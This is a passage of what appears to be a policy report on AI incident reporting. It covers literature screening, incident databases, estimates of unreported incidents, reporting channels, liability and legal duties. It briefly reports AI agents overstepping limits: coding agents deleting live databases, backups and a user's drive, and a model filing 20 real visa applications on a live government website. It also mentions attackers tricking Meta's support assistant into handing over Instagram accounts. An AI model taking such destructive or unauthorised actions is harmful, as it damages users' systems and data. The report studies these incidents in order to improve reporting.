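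A drug company must file an individual report on a case in a paper if there is an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter (usually the author), a suspected side effect and a suspected drug, even without proof that the drug was responsible. If the paper names the active substance but no brand, a company that sells the substance must still report the case unless it can rule out its own product, for example because the patient took tablets and it sells only injections. Studies that give results for groups, without identifiable patients, don't require individual reports, but companies must consider them in their wider safety reviews.

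The reporting period starts on "day zero", when the company, or a contractor searching on its behalf, becomes aware of a paper containing the four elements. The company then has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report any other. A side effect that puts someone in hospital is serious, so an illness like the bromide patient's would have to be reported within 15 days if a drug had caused it. The agency itself screens the literature for several hundred common substances and enters the cases in the EU's database, so that companies don't all report the same paper.

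### What a similar duty for AI would need

The Code requires signatories to review research papers but sets no schedule. If the Code adopted a weekly search, it should cover preprints as well as journals, because AI researchers often post preprints, which are papers made public before a journal has reviewed them. A Danish team posted a study of psychiatric records as a preprint in November 2025. Moore and colleagues note that it found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. A journal didn't publish the study until 2026, so a developer that searched only journals would have found it later than one that also searched preprints.

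A wider search produces far more to read. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 3,137 articles, of which 119 met its criteria and only seven focused on psychosis. Searching papers for "ChatGPT" is also harder than searching them for most drug names, because many papers mention ChatGPT only as a tool the researchers used. Software would have to do the first screening.

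Cases are harder to handle when the paper doesn't name the product. If AI companies had to report every case they couldn't rule out, as drug companies do, every chatbot maker might report Aquilina's patient. It would be better to require developers to write to the authors and ask which product the patient used and when. A developer could use the dates to work out which model versions it was offering. Journals could save time by asking authors for the product, the dates and whether they had read the conversation. A developer would still need the patient's consent to get the account name from the doctors.

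The Code already gives developers 15 days to report serious harm to health, the same as the drug rule. But the deadline starts once a developer has a reason to suspect that its model was involved, and a company could correspond with a paper's authors for weeks before accepting that it has one. A clearer rule would start the deadline when an employee or contractor reads a paper that links the company's product to a serious harm. The AI Office could also screen the literature centrally, which would particularly help smaller developers.

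### Delay, selection and depth

Even a weekly search will find incidents late, because papers take time to publish. Caldwell and Ho submitted their short report on 15 August 2025, and it appeared four and a half months later, on 30 December. A developer may have replaced the model by then. The patient Pierre and colleagues described had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when she relapsed.

Journals also favour new kinds of case. Pierre and colleagues, Shah and Morrin, Caldwell and Ho, and Aquilina all present their case as the first, or among the first, of its kind. A doctor who sees a tenth similar patient may not write a report, or may struggle to publish it. The number of case reports could therefore fall while the number of patients rises. All five reports also come from American or British doctors, so they add little about the rest of Europe.

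But the few cases that do appear can show a developer how a conversation went wrong, which a news story or screenshot rarely does. In the case Pierre and colleagues reported, ChatGPT gave a sensible warning but also encouraged the hope it had warned against. A developer with the chat logs could run the same messages on its current model to see whether it still encourages that hope.

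## Incident databases: how they are built and how much they miss

Incident databases save developers some of the work of searching court papers, local news and medical journals, because editors or software have already collected many of these documents. One of the best known is the AIID. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), its aim came from aviation, where incident reporting has helped make flying much safer. But pilots and airlines report directly to aviation's schemes, while the AIID relies mostly on published accounts. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME that the database misses even some incidents that journalists cover.

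### What the AIID accepts

The AIID separates reports from incident records. A report is one document, such as an article or a court filing. An incident record is the editors' short account of an event, with every report about that event attached. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later. Editors following the October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor would add the regulator's notice to the existing record. AIM might well create a second record because of its four-day limit.

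Before creating a record, editors ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, rather than a general risk or trend?
2. Did the event involve an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm?
4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The case of the man who ate sodium bromide instead of salt passes all five. His poisoning was a specific event with real harm, he named ChatGPT, and his doctors published the case. For the third question, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the man's account is right, it probably wouldn't have. A leak of staff data from a company's AI project would fail this question if an ordinary password mistake caused it.

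The fourth question excludes events that were only annoying. Editors don't create a record when thousands of people can't reach a chatbot for an hour, unless the outage had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. An invented legal citation normally counts once a lawyer files it in court, but not if the lawyer catches it in a draft.

The AIID generally counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. In the guide's example, a robot moves dangerously until a worker nearby cuts the power, which is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. The Code's definition of a near miss doesn't make this distinction, so the second event might count under the Code. A developer looking for near misses will therefore find few in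 the AIID where a safeguard only just worked, although those might be the most useful for improving a safeguard.

Editors base each record on the best public source available. Atherton and McGregor rank primary documents first, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. Independent reports with clear sourcing rank second, followed by specialist or local sources that have facts nobody else has. A first-hand social media post ranks last, for use when it is the only direct evidence. When sources are equally good, editors prefer the earliest one that is free to read.

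AIID editors record allegations without judging whether they are true, so titles often include words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". Editors can leave these words out once a court or regulator has found a violation, but they keep them after a settlement in which the company admitted nothing. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record. A record that names a developer's model is a good reason to open an investigation, and perhaps enough for the reasonable suspicion that starts the Code's deadlines, but it isn't a finding against the developer.

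The guide also forbids editors from guessing who made an AI system. They can't name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google based on a system's style or on the fact that most people use that company's products. This rule protects companies from false accusations, but it also increases the number of incidents that a developer can't find by searching for its own name.

### Four collections compared

The AIID is one of several public collections, which differ in what they accept and where they get it.

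| Collection | Where entries come from | Who checks them | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' own searches, mostly of news | Editors at the Responsible AI Collaborative and its community | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | About 1,600 incidents (July 2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions, mostly of news and trade media | Reviewers, before publication | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 905 entries (May 2024); more than 1,000 by September 2026 |
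| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AIID's reports | A language model, with spot checks by people | The AIID's definition | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Contributors' submissions | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have harmed anyone | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports (early 2026) |

The AIID figure adds the 148 incidents it gained from May to July 2026 to the 1,460 that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives for the spring. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives the figure of 905 entries for AIAAIC. AIAAIC's figure for September 2026 is a minimum, worked out from a study that merged the two databases and found 2,872 separate incidents. The AIID can't have supplied many more than 1,600 of them, so over 1,000 must have come from AIAAIC alone.

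AIAAIC has a wider scope than AIID because it includes "controversies". One of its 2024 entries concerns the material Adobe used to train its Firefly model. AIID editors would accept an event about the collection of training data only if they also found harm that the AI itself had helped to cause.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a language model produces the MIT tracker by classifying the AIID's reports, for example by impact on national security. This makes the reports easier to sort and compare. But the tracker doesn't include events the AIID missed, and finding an event in both is not independent confirmation.

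AVID is the security-focused collection of the four, though its entries also cover bias and poor performance. In one example from the survey by Krawczyk and colleagues, a program that rates whether a text is positive or negative gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]". AVID accepts such weaknesses even if they have harmed nobody. A developer can use it to decide what to test, but would learn little from it about who has already been hurt.

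### How a search of Balkan media changed the count

Between February and April 2026, the AIID added 109 incidents. Atherton reports that many were older events the database had missed, and that he had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe.

The largest group, 22 of the 109 records, was scams that used fake or manipulated videos and similar material. At least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. These typically showed a local doctor or celebrity promoting a medical product, and one from Croatia misused the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić. Without those nine, the group would have had 13 records and might not have been the largest, since there were 16 on political misinformation.

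Seven of the nine scams date from 2023 or 2024. A graph of records by the month the AIID added them would show a wave of Balkan medical scams in spring 2026, although only the effort to find them had certainly increased. If editors searched Portuguese or Greek sites next, Portugal or Greece would probably appear to have a problem too. A graph by event date would not show that wave, but its counts for earlier years keep growing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a widely used chart of the AIID's counts, warns that the figures for past years can change.

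A small number of people do most of this work. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them (84%), according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Most contributors submit incidents they come across in articles rather than searching systematically, though some use keyword alerts, and some use language models or Google Translate for foreign news. The languages these people read and how much spare time they have must affect what the database contains.

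The AIID's newer records also seem to have fewer reports each. In August 2024 the database had 3,545 reports on 721 incidents, or 4.9 per incident. By March 2026 the MIT tracker's copy had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, which is only about three more reports for each added incident. Editors may be finding more events that few outlets reported, which would improve the database's coverage. But famous older incidents have also had more time to accumulate reports, so the difference doesn't prove that the search has improved.

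### How late the records are

The AI Incident Database (AIID) charts reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time between the date of an incident and the publication of the first report on it. Another chart, the media landscape, shows how many reports each outlet has supplied. A developer could use it to check whether the database has any sources from the countries where the developer sells its products.

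The lag between an incident and its first public report is hard to measure because editors often don't know when the incident happened. They use the date of the harmful event if they can find it. If they can't, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report. Using the report date makes the lag zero by definition, even if the harm had gone on for a year. Recent incidents also seem to have short lags, because those that will take two years to become public aren't in the database yet.

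*Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study that merged three databases, identified when the harm began for 4,276 of 9,001 incidents. Where both dates were known, the date in the database was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for the middle half of these incidents the gap ranged from 5 to 485 days. Each database dates its records differently, so this is only a rough estimate of the AIID's reporting lag, but it shows that a database's date can be a poor guide to when people were first harmed.

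A record can also appear long after its listed date, as the one about Modrić did. Databases will therefore rarely give the first warning to a developer who has only days to report a serious incident. They are better for checking whether something similar has happened before.

### Merging three databases

*Whose Risks Count?* identified 9,001 incidents in AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC by combining records of the same event. It first joined records that shared a web address or an AIID number. A language model then screened the remaining AIM events and dropped those in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Software grouped records that had similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and the language model split each group into separate incidents. In unclear cases, the model had to keep records separate, because the researchers preferred a duplicate to a lost incident.

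Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,129 (68%) appeared only in AIM. The other 2,872 were in the AIID, AIAAIC or both, and the study doesn't give the number of these that were also in AIM. So at most 32% of the incidents were in both AIM and a database edited by people.

AIM's share partly reflects its method, since software that scans the world's news every day will find local stories that no volunteer has submitted. But the screening removed AIM records that described no harm, so the 6,129 aren't just warnings and forecasts. Some will be duplicates that the cautious merging left in. Even so, a developer that checked only the AIID would probably miss thousands of reported incidents.

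The researchers then compared the incidents with what companies tell investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved at least one registered company, and the researchers had filings from both before and after the incident for 1,901 of these.

In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), the company had disclosed no risk of that type beforehand and didn't do so in its next filing either. In December 2018, for instance, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon mentioned no harm from AI in its annual reports before or after the accident. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

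Disclosure depended on the kind of harm. Companies' filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases involving damage to society, such as disinformation or mass surveillance. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harm when someone can make them pay for it, and that no particular person can sue over harm to democracy. They couldn't test this directly because they had no data on what the incidents cost.

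Companies have been disclosing more in their filings, which left out the type of risk involved in 68% of incidents in 2022 but 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of the new text, however, is general warnings. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its filing to refer to the incident's technology, product or harm. Filings are therefore a poor way to find incidents that the press has missed, at least until the rules require companies to describe individual events.

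### 600 incidents or 57

Similar searches of two databases can return very different counts. On 1 August 2024, Ledford searched AIM and the AIID for incidents affecting workers and found 600 in AIM and 57 in the AIID (*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, 2025). The two searches measured different things, so these counts don't show that AIM is ten times as thorough.

The AIM search covered only the United States, from January 2023 to August 2024. AIM's software had tagged all 600 incidents as affecting "workers", a label that also included people who build AI systems. It had marked 35% of them as future threats, which leaves about 390 that might already have happened. Many concerned the arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes over AI had received heavy coverage.

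The AIID had no such tag, so Ledford downloaded the whole database, covering all countries and years. He searched it for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death", and found matches in about 126 incidents. He sorted these by hand and kept 57 in which AI had contributed to harm or risk for people at work. He left out speculation, most deepfakes, and decisions about unemployment benefits.

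The results also depended on the search terms. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about work, compared with 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation", a word that also appears in stories about payments to consumers. The search would have missed any incident whose reports used none of the seven terms. Ledford concluded that neither database described harm to workers well enough to support policy on it.

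A more careful comparison found almost the reverse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched both databases for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or suicide among American users, or failing to discourage it. For 2025, it found 77 matches in AIM and 12 in the AIID. Removing duplicates and articles that combined many cases or described a general pattern left only three separate cases in AIM. In the AIID, six of the 12 matches were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests or general accounts.

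So AIM had more than six times as many matches as the AIID, but only half as many cases. These numbers are so small that a few decisions about what to count could change them, but they show how much of AIM's lead in matches can come from repeated and general coverage. A regulator that compared the two databases' raw counts would learn more about how they are edited than about chatbot incidents.

### Estimating what every list misses

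The AIID held only a small fraction of the incidents found on X, perhaps partly because its editors would have rejected those that did little harm. But an incident must pass other filters too. The *Pragmatic classification framework* lists six in all: someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass it on to someone who reports it, and then the database must find the report and have a definition that includes the event. The losses multiply, so if half the incidents passed each filter (an invented figure), only one in 64 would reach the database. In a country with few reporters, an incident involving a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes might well fail the first filter because nobody notices the harm.

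Biologists have a method for estimating what they haven't seen, called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of patients. If one list has n1 cases, the other has n2, and m cases are on both, the total is roughly

n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 50 are in both. The second database then has half of the first one's incidents. If it also has half of all other incidents, its 200 are half of the total, so there were about 400. Together the two databases have 250 different incidents, so about 150 are in neither.

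Nobody can yet do this properly for AI incidents, because the most important number is missing. In *Whose Risks Count?*, the two edited databases had 2,872 incidents between them, and AIM had 6,129 others plus the unknown number it shared with them. The estimate depends heavily on that unknown number:

| Incidents in both (invented) | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 38,100 |
| 1,000 | about 20,500 |
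| 2,000 | about 11,700 |

Anyone with the full merged records could count the actual overlap. Publishing that count would narrow this range to a single figure, but that figure wouldn't be the true number of AI incidents.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on the same news coverage break this assumption badly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 incidents occur and 300 reach the news. One database records 150 of the 300 and another records 200, with 100 in both. The formula gives 150 × 200 / 100 = 300, which is the number of incidents in the news. The other 700 don't affect the estimate because neither database could have found them.

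The estimate falls further if some incidents are much more prominent than others. Suppose 100 of the 300 incidents in the news are so famous that both databases include them. The first database also includes 50 of the other 200, and the second includes 100, with 25 in both. The databases still hold 150 and 200 incidents, but they now share 125. The estimate drops to 240, which is below the 300 incidents in the news.

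Other errors push the estimate up. If software fails to match two records of the same event, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large. The cautious merging in *Whose Risks Count?* would tend to have this effect. So would comparing databases with different definitions, since AIAAIC includes controversies that don't qualify for the AIID. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out the effect of shared news.

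A better estimate would need lists compiled from different kinds of sources. Researchers could compare hospital records with complaints to a regulator, for one kind of harm in one region over the same months. These records wouldn't be fully independent, because a patient whose doctor has written down a chatbot's advice may be more likely to complain. But the comparison would include people whose cases never reached a journalist, which a comparison between AIM and the AIID cannot do.

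### What the records can support

Even a complete list of incidents would need usage figures alongside it, which AIM's count and the count on X both lacked. The *Pragmatic classification framework* gives rough estimates for its question about self-harm. It estimates that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

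By these figures, the number of bad conversations rose by about two thirds while their share fell from 60% to 33%, so the average conversation had become safer but more people were being harmed. Matches in the AIID rose from two to 12 over the same period, and a reader who saw only that increase might conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

The estimates are rough. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT to every chatbot, though companion chatbots may respond quite differently. Their model gave a probability of only 59% that use was rising while the rate of harm was falling. But even weak figures on use can prevent a serious misreading of the incident count, and developers have much better usage data.

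Ranking companies by their number of records can also mislead. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company may have many records because it sells many products, or because editors once applied a tag too freely. Merging two entries for the same company can also suddenly raise its total. The AIID uses "deployer" for anyone who used the system in an incident, including attackers. When hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts, the AIID listed them as deployers alongside Meta.

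Many incidents can't be counted when ranking organisations. In *Whose Risks Count?*, 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents involved deliberate misuse, and 1,706 of those had no named provider or deployer of the AI. A company whose image generator is popular with scammers could look blameless because nobody could tell which tool the scammers had used.

The makers of models inside other companies' products are hard to find in incident databases, as they are in news stories. The researchers gained only 53 incidents when they added suppliers of components such as general-purpose models. The true number must be higher, because they could count only companies registered with the American regulator, and OpenAI and other private developers were not.

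The databases are much more useful for questions that don't need a total. One well-documented record is enough to show that a kind of harm can occur. After reading about the Balkan scams, for example, a safety team could test whether its video generator will imitate doctors who are known only locally. The AIID also marks some events as *variants* of earlier ones, which means the same system caused similar harm in a similar way. A variant is a strong sign that the developer's first fix didn't work.

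Records about different companies can be just as helpful. The 109 incidents from early 2026 include reports that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live systems and backups of DataTalks.Club, that Google's Antigravity wiped a user's whole drive while trying to clear a cache, and that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. Nobody knows how many tasks such agents complete without deleting anything, but these reports give a developer about to release another one enough reason to test what it does when it has permission to delete files, and to keep the backups where it can't reach them.

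## Getting downstream companies, users and others to report

Incident databases mostly list events that someone has already made public. A direct report can reach a developer or regulator sooner and include details no newspaper has, because it comes from the victim or the company whose product was involved. But that person or company has to notice the problem, find somewhere to report it and decide reporting is worth the trouble.

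### Where a report can go in December 2026

Signatories to the Code commit to telling people about direct reporting channels, if there are any. Several exist, but most accept only certain kinds of report.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it accepts | What the reporter gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contact form | Anyone | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| Developer's bug bounty | Anyone who follows the programme's rules | Flaws of the kinds the company lists | Money, if the company accepts the finding |
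| AI Office: downstream complaints | Companies that build on another developer's model | Alleged breaches of the rules for general-purpose models | A reference number |
| AI Office: general complaints | Any person or organisation | Alleged breaches involving AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | A reference number, and sometimes a referral to a national authority |
| AI Office: whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and breaches of the AI Act | Progress updates through a secure inbox |
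| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | "Critical safety incidents" under SB 53 | The law requires no reply |
| AIID and AIAAIC | Anyone | Mostly links to published accounts | A public record, if the editors accept it |

The developer is the obvious first place to report an incident, since it can change the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of frontier models to publish a way for people to contact them, but an ordinary email address would probably meet that requirement. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always seem to record what harm had occurred. Bug bounties pay for flaws that a researcher can demonstrate, but a patient who fell ill after taking a chatbot's advice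 may not be able to demonstrate one, and may not have a copy of the conversation.

The AI Office has three tools for different people. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, is for downstream companies that think a model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which include the duty to report serious incidents. The complaint must give the developer's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for alleging a breach, according to Article 89 on ai-act-law.eu.

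Suppose an app company warns a developer that the developer's model told a patient to take four times the safe dose of a drug, and that the patient is now in intensive care. If the developer ignores the warning, the app company could complain that the developer failed to track and report a serious incident. But the original warning wouldn't fit the complaint form, because the developer may not have broken any rule at that point.

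Members of the public can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but only for AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that these are mainly systems made by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same group. A ChatGPT user could therefore complain about ChatGPT, but someone using a pharmacy's app that runs on OpenAI's model would generally have to complain to a national authority. The tool also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so people can't use it to complain that a developer failed to report an incident.

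Both complaint forms require the sender's name and contact details. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people professionally connected to a provider. The tool opened in November 2025, and Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for legal protection against retaliation. All three tools are mainly for reporting breaches of the law, but most victims know only that something went wrong.

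California's channel looks simpler. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. The law requires a report to include the date, a short description, whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model, and why it counts as a critical safety incident.

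Few people outside a developer could answer the last of these, and few of the incidents they see would qualify. The man who ate sodium bromide was seriously ill, but nobody had stolen a model or lost control of one. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Mission Local reported that, at a hearing on 10 August, a senior official in the Office of Emergency Services said even the July intrusion at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

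The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Both kinds are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even state legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and no earlier count seems to have been published. The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it could leave out many reports from the public.

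*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois could have the same problem, because California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks there.

Public databases require less from the person reporting, usually just a link to a published account. A victim whose story no outlet has covered could publish a first-hand account and submit it, although AIID editors rank such posts below other sources. A successful submission creates a record that developers and researchers can find, but the editors can't order a company to investigate or pay compensation.

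### Why people don't report

A better reporting form won't help people who haven't noticed a problem, and many never learn that AI was involved. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees the rejection email but not the score that a hiring tool gave the application. The survey by Mittal and colleagues suggested that people who know they are using AI can also miss failures, including the most severe ones.

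When people notice a problem, they tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on consumer products in general. Consumers who had a problem told the retailer or service provider in 81% of cases, the manufacturer in 26% and a government agency in only 10%. (Some told more than one.) If people do the same with AI products, most complaints about a pharmacy's chatbot will go to the pharmacy, and the model's developer will hear of them only if the pharmacy passes them on.

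Reporting also takes effort, and people have little reason to bother if they expect nothing to happen. A reference number shows that a complaint has arrived, but not that anyone has acted on it. California's law doesn't guarantee members of the public even confirmation that their complaint arrived.

Others fear the consequences of reporting. Wei and Heim found that in other industries, fear of identification, reprisals or a damaged reputation is a main reason individuals don't report, and that this fear persists even in anonymous schemes. To report an incident, an AI user may have to hand over a conversation about suicide or illegal drugs. A programmer reporting a deleted database may have to admit having given an agent permission to delete it.

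Most of this evidence concerns workers and shoppers, whose reasons may differ from those of chatbot users. A developer could learn more by testing reporting options on its own users. For example, it could show half of them a "report harm" button next to each answer and the other half a link in a help menu, then compare how many genuine cases each group sends.

### A record that can be used in court

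Companies that build products on AI models have their own reasons for keeping quiet about incidents, and *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains one of them. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, wanted companies and governments to collect and share incidents. Eight years after he began, this hasn't happened in the way he had hoped, and he largely blames liability law.

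A person suing a company for damages generally has to show that they suffered harm. A company's internal list of AI incidents records harms, often with their causes, and a court may order the company to hand it over. A more honest and detailed list is more useful to the other side's lawyers, so the companies that best understand how their AI fails have a reason not to write it down.

McGregor thinks the danger is growing because courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the result.

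He advises companies to keep collecting incidents internally, and to have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Many companies already keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without describing them as harm.

This would help a company's own engineers, but outsiders might learn less. Engineers can fix the product using a requirement that "the agent must ask before deleting a backup", but a regulator couldn't tell from it how many customers had lost their data. Avoiding a formal incident list may not protect the company much, since a court can ask for the complaints too. A company with 40 unanswered emails about the same fault could look worse than one with a record of fixing it.

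Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, makes a similar point in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A company that is sued has to show it acted reasonably, and taking part in an incident reporting scheme and acting on the reports would be evidence that it did. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replies that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Neither gives figures on how reporting has affected lawsuits.

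Jeanmarie and Thierer could both be right, but about different companies. A record helps a company that learned of a fault and fixed it, but hurts one that knew about it and did nothing. If so, the companies with the worst problems have the strongest reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and to label the data as security incidents. Governments have helped share information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people agree that everyone benefits. A government list of harmful products is much harder to set up because it can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Once a system for security incidents works, a government could extend it to other kinds of harm.

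Security incidents may well be the easiest place to start, but a scheme limited to them would miss much of what developers most need to hear from outsiders. It would cover the Copilot flaws and the Hugging Face intrusion, but not the bromide poisoning, the patients whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, or a biased hiring tool.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would cover more than security problems. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, or H.R. 9333 (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to the House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. An amended text (House Science Committee, 2026) would let NIST build a new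 national database or adapt an existing one, and an outside organisation could run it.

McGregor likes that the bill starts with a voluntary programme and tries to define the full range of terms, from vulnerabilities to accidents and misuse, but he expects a difficult political fight over the definitions. Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A voluntary programme would also let a company that fears lawsuits report nothing.

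### What a legal duty changes

Hospital reporting suggests that a legal duty to report can greatly increase the number of incidents reported. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems that collected medical incidents in New York State. Hospitals had to report to the state's system, which recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 from New York over a similar period.

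The compulsory system therefore recorded about 63 times as many events, but the duty to report may not explain the whole gap. The Joint Commission's system was for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's may have included milder ones. Dixon and Frase also credit the state's data with making surgery safer. New York introduced new procedures in 2001, and operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, although numbers that small can change by chance.

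Their example from driving has similar problems. Between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After it ordered companies to report crashes, it recorded 522 in less than two years. But the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and the number of cars with these systems was growing.

Kesari's research on data breaches, which Wei and Heim describe, is better evidence that a duty to report can reduce harm. In American states that required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies improved their security to avoid having a breach to report.

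Kesari also found that because some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies didn't report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the key needed to read the data. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers behaved similarly when NHTSA's rules on safety defects were unclear. During investigations, some denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem NHTSA had identified.

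A duty to report therefore needs a clear definition, and SB 53's is clear but very narrow. The law's penalties are also modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. At NHTSA's maximum daily rate, the penalty for an unreported crash would pass $1 million in 36 days.

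These duties also apply to relatively few companies. By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI, according to the 2026 version of Wei and Heim's paper. China also requires AI services to give users a way to report problems. In Europe and California, the company behind a pharmacy's chatbot will usually have no duty to report a harmful answer, unless the chatbot counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act or a regulated product such as a medical device.

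The US federal government has recently started asking for reports too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. That process is for AI companies, so it wouldn't give users anywhere to report.

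Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but keep reporting voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Thierer worries that a broad duty to report would burden companies and produce little useful information, and suggests focusing on critical incidents. Both would concentrate on the most serious events, though they disagree about lawsuits.

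### Pilots, railways and doctors

Since 1975, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have voluntarily sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an average of over 40,000 a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, gave the job of running the system to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone who reports.

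NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to take action against the people who sent them. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it will usually waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

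Wei and Heim studied this scheme as part of a review of reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and dams. They identified seven choices in the design of a reporting system:

- whether its purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold someone responsible;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights;
- whether it includes hazards and near misses as well as harm;
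- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- who gets to know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

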